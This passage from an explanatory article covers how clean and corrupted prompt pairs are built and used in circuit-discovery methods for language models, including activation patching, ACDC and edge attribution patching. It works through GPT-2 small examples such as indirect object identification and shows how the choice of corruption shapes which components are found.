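# Contrastive prompt pairs in circuit discovery: how they are built and what hand-writing them limits

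## Circuits, activation patching and the two prompts it compares

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding which internal parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to recover the algorithms a trained network runs by examining its internal computations. For language models, most of these methods compare a model's runs on two prompts. The clean prompt makes the model show the behaviour. The corrupted prompt, which many papers call the counterfactual, is the same except that it changes or omits the information that drives the behaviour. The two prompts and their answers form a contrastive pair. A researcher runs the model on both prompts, copies some of the activations from one run into the other and measures how the output changes. This picks out the parts of the model that process the difference between the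 prompts, so the result depends on the choice of prompts.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A common first name is often a single token, while a rarer one may take two or three. Circuit researchers study transformers, and they usually describe the internals using the framework in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. At the end, it turns the vector at the last position into a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to come next.

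Between those two steps, each position in the text has a running vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. There are two kinds of layer. An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work independently and in parallel. Each head moves information by reading from the stream at one token's position and writing to it at another's. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a plain feed-forward network that transforms what is already present at each position. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has 12 blocks, each with one attention layer of 12 heads and one MLP layer, for a total of 144 heads.

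Because every component adds its output to a shared sum, one can draw the model as a graph. Each head and each MLP layer is a node, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define the term practically, as a small part of the graph that can, by itself, do much of what the whole model does on a task. They point out that, on this definition, the circuit depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures success, and that a single task may have several equally good circuits.

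### The standard task

Researchers have analysed indirect object identification (IOI) more often than any other behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* with prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO). John is the subject, and his two mentions are called S1 and S2. An obvious algorithm for the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

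GPT-2 small is good at this. Wang and colleagues found that it gave the indirect object a higher probability than the subject in 99.3% of over 100,000 examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a much lower accuracy for the same model, 79.7%, presumably because "Mary" there has to be more probable than every other token, not only "John". It still used IOI, four years after Wang and colleagues, because the right answer is one token and therefore easy to score, the experimenter controls how the sentences vary, and there is an existing literature to check results against.

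### Why one prompt is not enough

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-2 small on the Mary and John sentence and records all its internal activations. Every attention head and MLP layer will have produced some output. The recording shows which components were active and where each head attended, but not which components the answer "Mary" depended on.

An older technique, probing, trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as the grammatical subject, from the recorded activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* by constructing a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role.

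Researchers can get causal evidence by switching a component off and checking whether the model's answer gets worse, but this doesn't show what the component contributes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates the problem with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The model's activations encode that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, that the landmark is the Colosseum, and that a place name should follow. Switching off a component that handles any one of these may change the answer. If the researcher instead swaps in activations from "The Louvre is in", everything the two prompts share stays the same, and only components that carry the landmark's identity can change the output. The experiment then tests whether a component matters for answering "Rome" rather than "Paris". Swapping in activations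 from an Italian version of the original sentence would pick out the components that represent the language.

### One pair, three runs

Activation patching performs the swap. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) breaks it into three runs of the model. The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for the TransformerLens software library, carries out these runs on IOI sentences in GPT-2 small. The prompts in the notebook's first pair differ in a single word, the second subject.

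| Run | Input | What the researcher does | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to | Saves every activation | +3.34 |
| Corrupted | When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to | Records the output | −3.20 |
| Patched | The corrupted prompt again | Overwrites one activation with its saved clean value and lets the run continue | Usually somewhere between the two |

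The last column is the logit difference, the raw score of the correct answer minus that of a competing one. A value of +3.34 means that the model makes "Mary" about 28 times as probable as "John". Unlike plain probability, the logit difference separates the choice between the two names from the recognition that a name should come next, as opposed to "the" or "them". That recognition is much of the work in completing the sentence, but it raises both names' scores together, so it cancels in the subtraction. A fixed preference for one name does not cancel this way. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, notes that GPT-2 small has a built-in bias of about one logit towards "John", the more common token, and recommends using each pair in both directions so that the bias averages out. The notebook does this with four pairs, giving eight prompts with a mean logit difference of +3.55. The corrupted mean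 is exactly −3.55 because the corrupted set is the same eight prompts in swapped order.

The third run is then repeated for each activation of interest. If overwriting a particular one brings the corrupted run back towards "Mary", that activation was enough to carry the information that distinguishes the prompts. (One can also copy in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and look for what breaks the answer.)

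The notebook patches the residual stream one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, only patching the S2 position has an effect, and it recovers almost the whole clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, counting from 0, the effect moves to the final token, "to", and stays there. Positions between S2 and the final token have no noticeable effect. Patching positions before S2 cannot have an effect, because the tokens there are the same in both prompts and later tokens cannot change their activations.

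Patching single heads shows that a few early heads matter at S2, among them head 0 in layer 3 and head 9 in layer 6. A middle group in layers 7 and 8 matters at the final token, as does a late group that includes head 9 in layer 9. Attention patterns suggest that the early heads detect that a name has occurred before, the middle heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, and the late heads copy the name that occurred once. The MLP layers contribute little apart from the first, which seems to act as an extension of the embedding in GPT-2 small whatever the task.

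This result has two limits. First, Nanda stresses that the experiment tracks where the model holds the information about which name is the second subject, but not what the model computes with it. Heads in layers 7 and 8 might carry the information that "John" is a duplicate, or they might carry only the name "John" and leave the comparison to later layers. The residual-stream results would look the same in either case. Second, both prompts contain two names and a gift, so comparing them can't reveal how the model recognises a name or works out that the sentence calls for one. Nanda notes that this is by design. A different corrupted prompt would reveal some of those processes.

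### Removing components

Patching one activation at a time produces a list of candidates for the circuit. To check that a proposed circuit can produce the behaviour on its own, researchers remove, or ablate, everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, which they call faithfulness. Three ablation methods are common.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. It needs no other prompt, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may rely on an earlier component's average output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in practice. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average over a set of reference prompts, which removes only the information that varies across the set. Resample ablation substitutes the component's value on one other prompt. When that prompt is the corrupted half of a pair, resample ablation is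 activation patching from the corrupted run into the clean one.

Only the first of these needs no further prompts. The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because every ordinary IOI sentence repeats a name and an average over those would have preserved the clue that the circuit uses. Heimersheim and Nanda generally favour a specific corrupted prompt over zeros or averages, because it gives more control and tends to leave the model in a state closer to those that occur in normal use.

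### Where the method came from

Two groups published the core idea in 2020, with different aims. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) adapted it from causal statistics, where mediation analysis separates a cause's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which then affects the disease too. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, treating a neuron or an attention head as the intermediate variable. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. With "nurse" changed to "man", the figures became 31.5% and 2.4%. To measure a component's contribution to this shift, which they called its indirect effect, they kept the nurse sentence as the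 input and set that one component to the value it took on the man sentence. Researchers can run both sentences through a model from an identical starting state, but in a clinical trial they can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, tested whether a network implements a particular algorithm. Their operation, the interchange intervention, replaces the vector at one location with the vector the network creates there on a second input. A 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers, where the hypothesis is that a certain location holds the sum of the first two. The network runs on 1, 2, 3, but the contents of that location are replaced with those from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right,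 the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The 2020 study made about seven million such swaps in BERT, an earlier language model, one for every pairing of the study's 2,678 examples. It found the predicted behaviour only on subsets of the data, the largest with 98 examples, though chance would almost never produce a subset even a quarter of that size. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) made the interchange intervention central to a general theory of what it means for an algorithm to describe a network.

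TransformerLens credits activation patching to a 2022 study of factual recall known as ROME, but both of these papers came earlier. Wang and colleagues, also in 2022, extended the idea to map an entire circuit. They worked backwards from the logits with a refinement called path patching, which confines each swap to chosen connections, and found 26 attention heads in seven classes. With everything else mean-ablated, the circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a faithfulness of 87%. The map was incomplete. When they removed the heads that copy the answer to the output, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They also searched for and found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

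In all three lines of work, people designed the contrast. Vig and colleagues chose "man" to replace "nurse", Geiger and colleagues generated their examples by hand, and Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates. Later methods automated much of the rest. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, course notes on ACDC, the first well-known algorithm of this kind, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) describe a three-step workflow. Researchers first pick a task, assemble a dataset that elicits it and choose a metric. They then decide which components are candidates, and finally they patch, removing whatever does not affect the metric. ACDC automates the third step. Someone still has to supply the second prompt, which must change only the thing under study and have a definite answer of its own.

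## How the difference between the prompts becomes a score

Given a contrastive pair, a circuit discovery algorithm scores each component or edge by how much it contributes to the difference between the two runs. The slowest algorithms intervene on the model once for every score, while the fastest estimate all the scores together from gradients. All of them use saved activations from the corrupted prompt, and how an algorithm uses those activations affects which parts of a circuit it can find.

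### Noising and denoising

The patching shown so far is called denoising. It copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean activation it replaced was necessary to maintain the behaviour.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these two tests are not symmetric. They imagine a circuit in which components A and B both feed a component C, which produces the answer. In an AND circuit, C needs the clean signal from both A and B, while in an OR circuit either one is enough.

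| Circuit | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | Breaks the answer |
| A OR B | Restores the answer | No effect, because B is still clean |

Denoising one component at a time misses both inputs of an AND circuit, because restoring one input has no effect while the other is still corrupted. Noising misses both inputs of an OR circuit, because either input is enough to produce the output. Both methods find the component that combines the inputs. Real transformers contain both structures. A later head that depends on an earlier one can act like an AND, and the backup heads that took over when Wang and colleagues removed part of the IOI circuit act like an OR.

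Heimersheim and Nanda's second example is a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the score of "Prize" when both words are present there. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effect of the earlier steps, and restoring it makes the corrupted head irrelevant. A successful denoising patch therefore shows that the clean information passes through that point, but not how it got there.

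To compare patches, researchers put them on a common scale. For denoising, the usual score is the fraction of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes:

restored fraction = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 1 after the patch. The patch has raised the logit difference by 3 of the 5 points between the two prompts, so it has restored 0.6 of the behaviour and scores 0.6. A patch with no effect scores 0, and one that fully restores the behaviour scores 1. Scores can fall outside that range because some components reduce the logit difference.

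A patch can get a middling score just by damaging the model. If the damage makes both names equally likely, the logit difference becomes 0, and the formula gives (0 + 2) / 5 = 0.4. Nanda points out that when the two prompts have equal and opposite logit differences, wiping out the output "restores" half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two answers' scores separately, to see whether the right one rose or the wrong one fell. The problem goes away if both answers are equally likely on the corrupted prompt, because such damage then leaves the score at 0.

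### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, the change reaches every later component that reads from it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to map the IOI circuit, confines the change to one connection. To noise the edge from component A to component B, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but changes B's input. That input is a sum of earlier components' outputs, and the researcher replaces A's output in the sum with the one A produced on the corrupted prompt. Every other component still receives A's clean output. B's new output then passes through the rest of the model, and the researcher measures the effect on the logit difference.

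Patching individual paths between components distinguishes structures that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also takes input from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching A changes the answer in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output changes it only in the second.

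In the Nobel circuit, path patching could show that the neuron receives "Peace" directly from the embedding and "Nobel" only through the head. To bring back "Prize" by denoising, the researcher needs to patch only the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron. Noising also reveals the link from the head to the neuron, because the model will still answer correctly if the researcher corrupts every path except that link and the other two.

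### ACDC removes one edge at a time

ACDC, short for Automatic Circuit DisCovery, applies such tests to the whole graph. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured each change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical. The algorithm works as follows:

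1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
2. Start with the full graph as the candidate circuit, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
3. At each node, take the incoming edges one by one. Replace the activation on the edge with its saved corrupted value, and run the candidate circuit on the clean prompts.
4. Measure how much further this moves the circuit's predictions from the full model's. If the KL divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
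5. Return the edges that remain.

Removing an edge here means feeding it activations from the corrupted prompt, so each test is a noising patch. Removed edges stay corrupted during later tests, so by the end most of the model is running on corrupted activations. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that departs further from the full model.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already mapped by hand. One was the circuit for the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the hand-made map, and they included all five of its component types.

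ACDC is worse at finding heads that lower the score of the right answer. On IOI, it never recovered these heads when it used the logit difference, and with KL divergence it recovered them only at very small thresholds. Its results also depended heavily on what replaced the removed activations. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it performed poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

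In an OR circuit, noising A and B separately would miss both, because each time the other still carries the clean signal. ACDC tests edges in sequence, so it removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the second. The order of testing therefore decides which one it finds. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) addresses this with two variants of ACDC. One works in the denoising direction, starting from the corrupted run and putting clean activations back. The other sums the changes from noising and denoising and removes an edge only if the total is below the threshold, making it much more likely to keep an edge that matters in only one direction.

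### Edge attribution patching

ACDC runs the model for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, estimates the effect of each patch instead of carrying it out. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the logit difference changes as one activation moves from its present value and everything else in the model stays fixed. Multiplying the gradient by the distance the patch would move the activation gives an estimate of the change in the logit difference. Nanda calculates that for GPT-2 XL, a larger model in the same family, patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes about 30,000 times as much computation as estimating the same effects.

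Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). It requires two forward passes, one on each prompt, to collect the activations. One backward pass from the clean run then supplies the gradient of the metric with respect to every component's input. For an edge from component u to component v:

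score = (clean output of u − corrupted output of u) · (gradient at the input of v)

The dot means multiplying each coordinate of the first vector by the matching coordinate of the second and adding the products. EAP averages the scores over many pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top ones. Real activations have hundreds of coordinates, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

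| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output of u | 2 | 1 |
| Corrupted output of u | 2 | −1 |
| Difference | 0 | 2 |
| Gradient at v | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0 | 1.0 |

The score is 0 + 1.0 = 1.0, so EAP predicts that corrupting this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.0. The first coordinate has the larger gradient, meaning the model's output is more sensitive to it than to the second. But it contributes nothing to the score, because its value is 2 on both prompts and the gradient is multiplied by a difference of zero.

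The score therefore cannot detect anything the two prompts share, which is why the IOI pair could not show how the model recognises a name. Exact patching has the same limitation as the linear estimate, because replacing 2 with 2 has no effect.

### Why the tokens have to line up

A component outputs one vector for each token position. EAP subtracts the two prompts' vectors position by position, which makes sense only if the words at each position correspond.

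Suppose the clean prompt ends in "John gave the bag to", with one token per word, and the corrupted prompt replaces "John" with a name that takes two tokens. Everything after the name shifts by one position. The algorithm then subtracts the new name's second token from "gave", "gave" from "the", "the" from "bag" and "bag" from "to". The corrupted prompt's final "to", where the model makes its prediction, isn't matched with any token in the clean prompt. Most of these differences are large, and they have nothing to do with who receives the bag. Multiplying them by the gradients gives high scores to edges that only carry information about which word is where.

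*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that discards misaligned pairs by default, to keep this spurious signal out of the scores. Activation patching and ACDC also require aligned pairs, because they copy activations from a position in one prompt to the same position in the other. With a misaligned pair, they would copy the wrong word's activation.

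### Averaging the gradient between the prompts

EAP measures the slope at the clean activation and assumes that it stays the same up to the corrupted activation. Suppose the logit difference rises one for one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, and is flat after that. The activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching would lower the logit difference by 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP gives a score of 2 × 0 = 0.

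In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) adapted a remedy called integrated gradients from research on which input words matter to a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, still uses the difference between the two activations, but multiplies it by the average gradient over several inputs that blend the corrupted prompt into the clean one. There is no English text halfway between "keys" and "key", so the method blends the token embeddings, which also requires aligned prompts.

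If the activation in the flat-curve example rises evenly as the input moves from the corrupted end to the clean end, five steps put it at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so the average slope is 0.4 and the score is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. This is close to the true effect of 1, and more steps would bring it closer. Hanna and colleagues found that five steps were enough in practice, though in theory they take about five times as much computation as EAP.

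The average also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric, which EAP can't do. EAP takes the gradient on the clean run, where the model's predictions are being compared with themselves. The divergence is therefore at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero and every edge scores zero. The average avoids this because it includes gradients on blended inputs, which are not zero.

### Faithfulness uses the same scale

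Ranking the edges produces a proposed circuit, which the researcher then has to test. In Hanna and colleagues' version of the faithfulness test, the model runs on the clean prompt while every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted run. If m is the resulting score on the task, b the full model's score on the clean prompt and b′ its score on the corrupted prompt, then:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

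Faithfulness is the restored fraction computed for a whole circuit instead of a single activation. The corrupted prompt supplies the activations for everything outside the circuit and also defines the zero point. If the circuit has no edges, every component receives corrupted input, so the model behaves exactly as it does on the corrupted prompt and the ratio is 0. If the circuit includes every edge, the ratio is 1. With the earlier logit differences of 3 for the clean prompt and −2 for the corrupted one, a circuit with a logit difference of 2.5 has a faithfulness of 4.5 / 5 = 0.9. If the corrupted prompt had a logit difference of 0 and the circuit still reached 2.5, the ratio would be 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which corrupted prompts were used. The 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit is on a different scale,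 because they divided by the full model's logit difference without subtracting a corrupted baseline.

Hanna and colleagues used this ratio to compare EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. The two gradient methods differed most on subject–verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet" should lead to "are") and on naming categories ("diamonds, and other" should lead to "gems"). On agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP had given a low score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, without which little else in the model works. Many of the heads it selected had no incoming edges, and removing these heads left the circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. EAP-IG avoided this. On IOI, however, EAP-IG did no better than EAP when both used the logit difference. Both levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6,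 while circuits from exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

The evidence from larger models is less favourable to EAP-IG. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared it with ACDC at equal circuit sizes, using pairs that differ at five token positions. In models with more than 160 million parameters, the EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy, while the ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. So although EAP-IG improves on EAP, it is not a substitute for real interventions.

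When the model scores almost the same on both prompts, the ratio's denominator is close to zero, so a small discrepancy between the circuit and the full model has a large effect on the ratio. Suppose the logit difference is 1.05 on the clean prompt, 1.00 on the corrupted one and 1.25 for the circuit. The circuit is 0.2 away from the full model, but its faithfulness is 0.25 / 0.05 = 5, or 500%. With a clean score of 3 and a corrupted score of −2, the same discrepancy would give a faithfulness of 1.04, or 104%.

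Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, documented a case of this in GPT-2 small. They measured unfaithfulness, the distance of the ratio from 1. For one subject–verb agreement sentence, it was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to around 80 as they added more edges. Such extreme values usually came from sentences on which the model itself barely distinguished the two prompts. Before division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those sentences than on others. Wu and colleagues conclude that the extreme scores mostly reflect the arithmetic of the ratio, and that comparing single sentences by faithfulness is unsafe. The library by Seth and colleagues reports the ratio as invalid when the denominator is too small or has the wrong sign. A near-zero denominator also indicates a problem with the pair itself, because the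 model's behaviour hardly differs between the two prompts and there is little for a circuit to explain.

### Where the gradient estimate fails

Syed and colleagues checked EAP's estimates against exact patching in a small model that completes Python documentation. The agreement was weak, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect linear fit), and EAP overestimated the typical effect by about a factor of two. EAP still matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of the three tasks they tried. A ranking can put the right edges near the top even when the individual estimates are poor. Similarly, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, but that it agreed better with exact patching on which few dozen edges mattered most.

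In GPT-2 small, Nanda found the linear estimate good for the outputs of individual heads but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. A head's output is a small part of the stream, so swapping it is a small change, which a straight line approximates fairly well. Swapping the whole stream is a large change, and layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer uses it, makes the model's response to that change far from linear.

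*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on these steps. It keeps the difference between clean and corrupted activations but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In effect, the backward pass treats certain quantities as constants, including the scaling factor in layer normalisation and the weights that determine where each head attends. *RelP* takes the same amount of computation as attribution patching. On 100 IOI pairs in GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates for the MLP layers had a correlation of 0.006 with exact patching, compared with 0.956 for *RelP*. The gains for attention layers were smaller, and the method needs suitable rules for each model architecture.

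*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) corrects the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series, the standard expansion of a function around a point. The gradient is the slope, and the next term accounts for how the slope changes along the way. In the two-coordinate example, corrupting the edge moves the second coordinate from 1 to −1, and EAP predicts a drop of 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. If the slope falls by 0.3 for each unit of that move, it goes from 0.5 to −0.1 and averages 0.2, so the real drop is only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The second-order term subtracts the extra 0.6 from EAP's estimate.

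Zhang and Wang show that this term can't be estimated accurately from the shape of the patched neuron's own activation function, because most of the curvature comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch. They found this contribution to be 2 to 66 times larger than the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting with the local value gave errors above 750%. Their method computes the network-wide term with one additional backward pass. A single correction can overshoot when the change is large, so the method divides large changes into several steps and corrects each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

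| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |

The correction is very effective on two of these, but it overshoots badly on a third until it is split into steps. On factual recall, most of the error remains. The correction is most useful for components near the cut-off for inclusion. In GPT-2 small, for example, head 11 in layer 4 helps detect the repeated name in IOI and ranks 7th by exact patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, while the corrected score ranked it 12th.

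Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by that of the original estimate to get a reliability score, where a high score warns that the estimate may be far off. In the worked example the score is 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.6. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only about a third of those were that far off. A researcher can correct just the flagged components.

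Wu and colleagues address a different weakness, which remains in EAP-IG. Averaging the gradients gives every step between the prompts equal weight, even when the activation changes more in some steps than in others. Suppose there are two steps, and the activation goes from 0 to 1.8 in the first and from 1.8 to 2.0 in the second. The logit difference rises one for one with the activation up to 1.8 and then stays flat, so the true effect is 1.8. With the slope taken at the start of each step, EAP-IG averages 1 and 0 and multiplies by the total change of 2, for a score of 1.0. Wu and colleagues' method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each slope by the change in activation during that step, which gives 1 × 1.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 1.8.

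Wu and colleagues prove that when an output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching would, and that the EAP-IG score can get the order wrong. The residual stream is such a sum, but a whole transformer is not, so the theorem does not guarantee a correct ranking of edges in a real model. To test stability, they drew four sets of 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit from each set and measured the Jaccard overlap between the circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped as much as EAP-IG's or more. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so the improvement is in how consistently CEAP finds the same edges from new pairs. They made these comparisons within one sentence template at a time, because different templates gave different circuits.

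## How the corrupted prompt decides what is found

Changing the corrupted prompt in a pair while keeping the clean one can change the list of important components. Often the new list covers a different part of the same circuit. Sometimes, though, the corruption disrupts the model's computation in ways that have little to do with the behaviour, and the list is misleading.

### Three ways to corrupt one sentence

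One example of a clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", with the answer "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt this prompt and the property that each one traces through the model. The table shows three of them, with only the names written out.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What stays the same | Heads the comparison can reveal |
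|---|---|---|---|
| John, Mary … Mary | Which name repeats, and so which name is the answer and where it stands | Two names, one of them repeated | Heads that carry the identity or position of the repeated name, and heads that copy the answer |
| John, Mary … Alice | Whether any name repeats | The first two names | Heads that detect a repetition, and heads that pass the result on |
| Alice, Bob … Carol | Every name, and whether one repeats | The sentence around the names | Any head that handles the names or the repetition |

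The TransformerLens notebook uses the swap in the top row, where both prompts contain a repeated name. A head that signalled only "this name has occurred before" would have the same output on both, so patching it would change nothing. Replacing the second "John" with "Alice" removes the repetition from the corrupted prompt, so patching can detect such a head. The corrupted prompt also no longer favors "Mary" or "John", so its logit difference should be close to zero, and a patch that only damages the model no longer gets an intermediate score.

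A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names contains nothing that points to the original answer. It is suitable for checking a complete circuit, but less so for working out what each head does, because heads that track names and heads that track repetition show up together.

Smaller edits can separate properties that the swap changes together. In the clean prompt the answer is the second name, and after the swap it is the first, so the answer and its position both change. If the corrupted names are "Mary, John … Mary", the answer is "John", which is still the second name. Heads that track only the position then no longer appear in the results.

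Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of corruption matters in GPT-2 small. Using 500 IOI sentences, they patched one head at a time from the clean run into the corrupted run, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. They compared the swap with a corruption that replaces the first two names and keeps the last, as in "Alice, Bob … John". Using the logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads with the swap. These heads are in the middle layers and steer later heads away from the repeated name. The swap

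 revealed only one of the three main name movers, the late heads that copy the answer to the output. When they replaced the first two names instead, they detected all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads.

The results probably differ because denoising depends on what the corrupted prompt still contains. After the swap, "Mary" and "John" are both present, so restoring the S-inhibition signal is enough to redirect the name movers to the right name. If the prompt contains "Alice" and "Bob" instead, the same signal can only redirect them from one wrong name to another. Restoring a name mover's output still works because that output already contains "Mary". A researcher who tried only one of these corruptions would have missed a stage of the circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different tokens wherever the task allows it.

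The corrupted prompt also affects which metrics work. GPT-2 small has two negative name movers, heads that lower the score of the right answer. Denoising detects one only if restoring the head's clean output makes that answer less likely. With three unrelated names, the probability of the original answer is already about 0.0005, so it can barely fall, and Zhang and Nanda found neither head when they measured probability. After the swap, the probability is 0.03, and they found one of the two. They found both heads under either corruption when they measured the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

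### Corrupting one word at a time

In the toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", the components that denoising finds also depend on the corrupted prompt. When that prompt was two random words, denoising found only the neuron that needs both "Nobel" and "Peace", and not the head that supplies it with "Nobel". Heimersheim and Nanda suggest two more corrupted prompts, each replacing only one word of the original.

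If the corrupted prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces "Nobel" with a random word, restoring the head's clean output brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron responds. Denoising therefore also finds the head. Restoring the embedding of "Peace" has no effect, because it is the same in both prompts. If the corrupted prompt instead keeps "Nobel" and replaces "Peace", restoring the embedding of "Peace" makes the neuron respond, while restoring the head's output has no effect because the head already carries "Nobel".

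| Corrupted prompt | Restoring the "Nobel" embedding | Restoring the head | Restoring the "Peace" embedding | Restoring the neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random words | No effect | No effect | No effect | Brings back "Prize" |
| Random word, then "Peace" | Brings back "Prize" | Brings back "Prize" | No effect | Brings back "Prize" |
| "Nobel", then random word | No effect | No effect | Brings back "Prize" | Brings back "Prize" |

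The last two rows together contain the whole circuit, which no single row does, and they also show which word each component depends on. Noising with random words finds all four parts but doesn't show which word each one depends on.

*Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea to logical reasoning. A step in a deduction has several parts, such as choosing which premise to use. For each part, the study uses a separate set of pairs in which the corrupted prompt changes only the relevant information, such as a fact's value or a rule's definition. The format and length stay the same, so a change in the output can be traced to that information.

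### The counterfactual as part of the task

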